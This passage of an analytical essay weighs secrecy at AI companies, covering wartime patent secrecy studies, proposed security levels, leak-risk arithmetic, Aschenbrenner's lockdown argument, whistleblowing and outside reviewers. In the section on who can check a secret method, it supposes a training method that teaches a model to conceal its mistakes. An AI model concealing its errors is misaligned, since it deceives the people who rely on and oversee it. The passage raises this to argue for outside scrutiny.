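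Gross also searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for technical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. New terms from secret patents became much more common in books and other patents from 1945, when the orders ended. But this evidence covers only open publications, so it would not include a spy's report to Moscow. Gross also left out the patents of the Manhattan Project.

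An AI company gives up less than these inventors did, because it can still use a secret method in its own products. The finding that companies abandoned whole fields is therefore weak evidence about AI. The lost follow-on work is more relevant, since researchers in a closed company can't build on results they never hear about, whether those come from a rival or another compartment. Even so, the patent classes with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. Gross couldn't determine the effect on invention as a whole because he had no suitable comparison group.

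### What restrictions do to the staff

Gross found no detectable loss of citations for companies that held wartime research contracts. These companies could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. This controlled sharing may have prevented the loss, which would support letting AI researchers request summaries from other compartments. But the contractors also had the government as a customer, so permission to share may not explain the difference.

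Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the burden on AI companies at each level but do not measure it. They expect noticeable constraints at ISL3 and a fundamental change in how people work at ISL4 and ISL5. Protecting methods disrupts daily work more than protecting weights does, because the rules have to cover documents and conversations, not just a few servers.

At ISL4, staff would report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and submit publications for review. They would also have to take holidays, so that irregularities could surface while they were away. ISL5 would end remote work on secret methods and might require living quarters on site. Keeping ISL5's most secret compartments completely separate would be especially hard in AI, where one person often has to combine ideas from several areas.

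Some researchers would rather leave than work under strict controls, and they take what they know with them. In an invented example, 50 people know a method, five of them leave each year, and each leaver has a 2% chance of passing it on in their next job. Together with the usual 0.1% risk of a deliberate leak per person, this gives a 14.0% chance that the method will leak in a given year. If strict monitoring stopped every deliberate leak but raised the number of leavers to eight, the chance would rise to 14.9%.

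The effect of monitoring depends on how staff react to it. They may accept logs of file access but resent reports on their friendships, or they may object mainly to false accusations. In the earlier example of a detector followed by human review, a company of 3,000 would wrongly accuse about 18 people a year. A company could introduce each measure in one team first and compare resignations there with those in other teams, although it would need large teams or several years to detect a modest difference.

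### The case for locking down now

Aschenbrenner wants companies to lock down their methods immediately, and he sees the resulting friction as a collective action problem. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown alone may lose to its competitors, but he thinks the United States would gain if every company accepted it. He also expects the government to demand strict security eventually, and thinks sudden restrictions would slow research far more than gradual ones.

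He also links secrecy to safety. A country with a lead of one or two years could spend an extra six months making a dangerous system safe, which a lead of one or two months would not allow.

His lockdown would go well beyond what a company can impose alone. It would include secure rooms for all research staff, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He wants the government to help, partly because it can threaten leakers with prison. A security expert he doesn't name told him that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights of the most advanced systems if that were its top priority.

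To answer the objection about slower research, Aschenbrenner compares an American edge based on 90% of the current pace with no edge at all, because rivals steal everything at once. That comparison assumes the worst about present security and the best about lockdown. Let a be the share of a company's advances that rivals get without lockdown, and b the share they get with it. A lockdown that slows research by 10% leaves the company with a larger exclusive advantage only if

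0.9 × (1 − b) > 1 − a.

If rivals now get everything, almost any reduction in their share is worthwhile. If they get half, lockdown has to bring their share below 44%. If they get only a tenth, even perfect secrecy would just break even. Their share, both before and after lockdown, includes whatever they obtain through hiring, publication, rediscovery and distillation, so lockdown can't realistically reduce it to zero.

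In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. He expected them to move years ahead if they kept their secrets. The four-month lag in early 2026 fits his warning, but it also fits the view that secrecy would never have given them a lead of years, because competitors could find or copy the same advances lawfully.

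### Who can check a secret method

Physicists also disagreed about secrecy. In 1939, Niels Bohr insisted that it must never enter physics, while Leo Szilard argued for withholding results that might help the Nazis build a bomb. A further objection to secrecy at an AI company is that the company may be hiding dangers from the public as well as methods from its rivals.

Suppose a training method improves a model's scores but also teaches it to conceal mistakes. Outside researchers who know about the method can look for that fault directly. If the company keeps the method secret, they can find the fault only by testing the finished model, and they may never ask a question that reveals it. The people who know about the method work for the company, and some may have built their careers on it, which might make them less willing to look for its faults.

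Compartments can also prevent employees from noticing a danger. One team may know that the model conceals mistakes, and another may know that a customer plans to use it in a hospital, while nobody outside senior management knows both. If an employee does notice and copies documents for a regulator, behaviour analytics will flag her as it would a thief, and an individual mark could identify her copy. The few people with access to everything would then have a great deal of power over what the staff, the board and the government learn.

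Supporters of strict security can reply that a company can give people a safe way to report problems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection among their ISL2 measures against insider threats. This makes sense, because an employee who trusts an official channel has less reason to go to a newspaper. The channel can work only if her managers do not control it and the people who receive her report are allowed to see the secret it concerns.

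American law gives whistleblowers some protection. Federal law grants immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. This immunity doesn't cover reports of practices that are dangerous but legal. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting employees responsible for managing the gravest risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. An engineer in another role who discovered the same danger might not be protected.

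A company can also admit outside reviewers whom it has vetted, as Anthropic has promised to do with independent evaluators. The added risk of a leak can be small. Adding ten reviewers to a compartment of 50 people raises the annual chance of a leak from 4.9% to 5.8% if the reviewers are as trustworthy as the staff. Reviewers who could see all 20 compartments would be far more attractive to spies. A company might therefore assign different reviewers to each compartment, but then none of them would see how the parts fit together.

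Reviewers could publish their conclusions without describing the method. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, and would have little reason to if the company chose them, paid them and could remove them.

People who agree about the value of safety can still disagree about lockdown because they make different factual assumptions. Aschenbrenner assumes that rivals steal most of the important advances and would take years to find them independently. Someone who expects rivals to find them within months will see little benefit in slowing research to prevent theft. People also disagree about whether a company's own staff would catch a dangerous method that outsiders would have caught.

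Companies could collect some of the missing evidence by recording, for each secret method, when they discovered it and when a competitor first published or released something equivalent. Some of those competitors would have had help from a leak, so the delays would tend to understate how long rivals need on their own. Even so, a few years of records would give a company a much better basis for deciding which methods to restrict access to.
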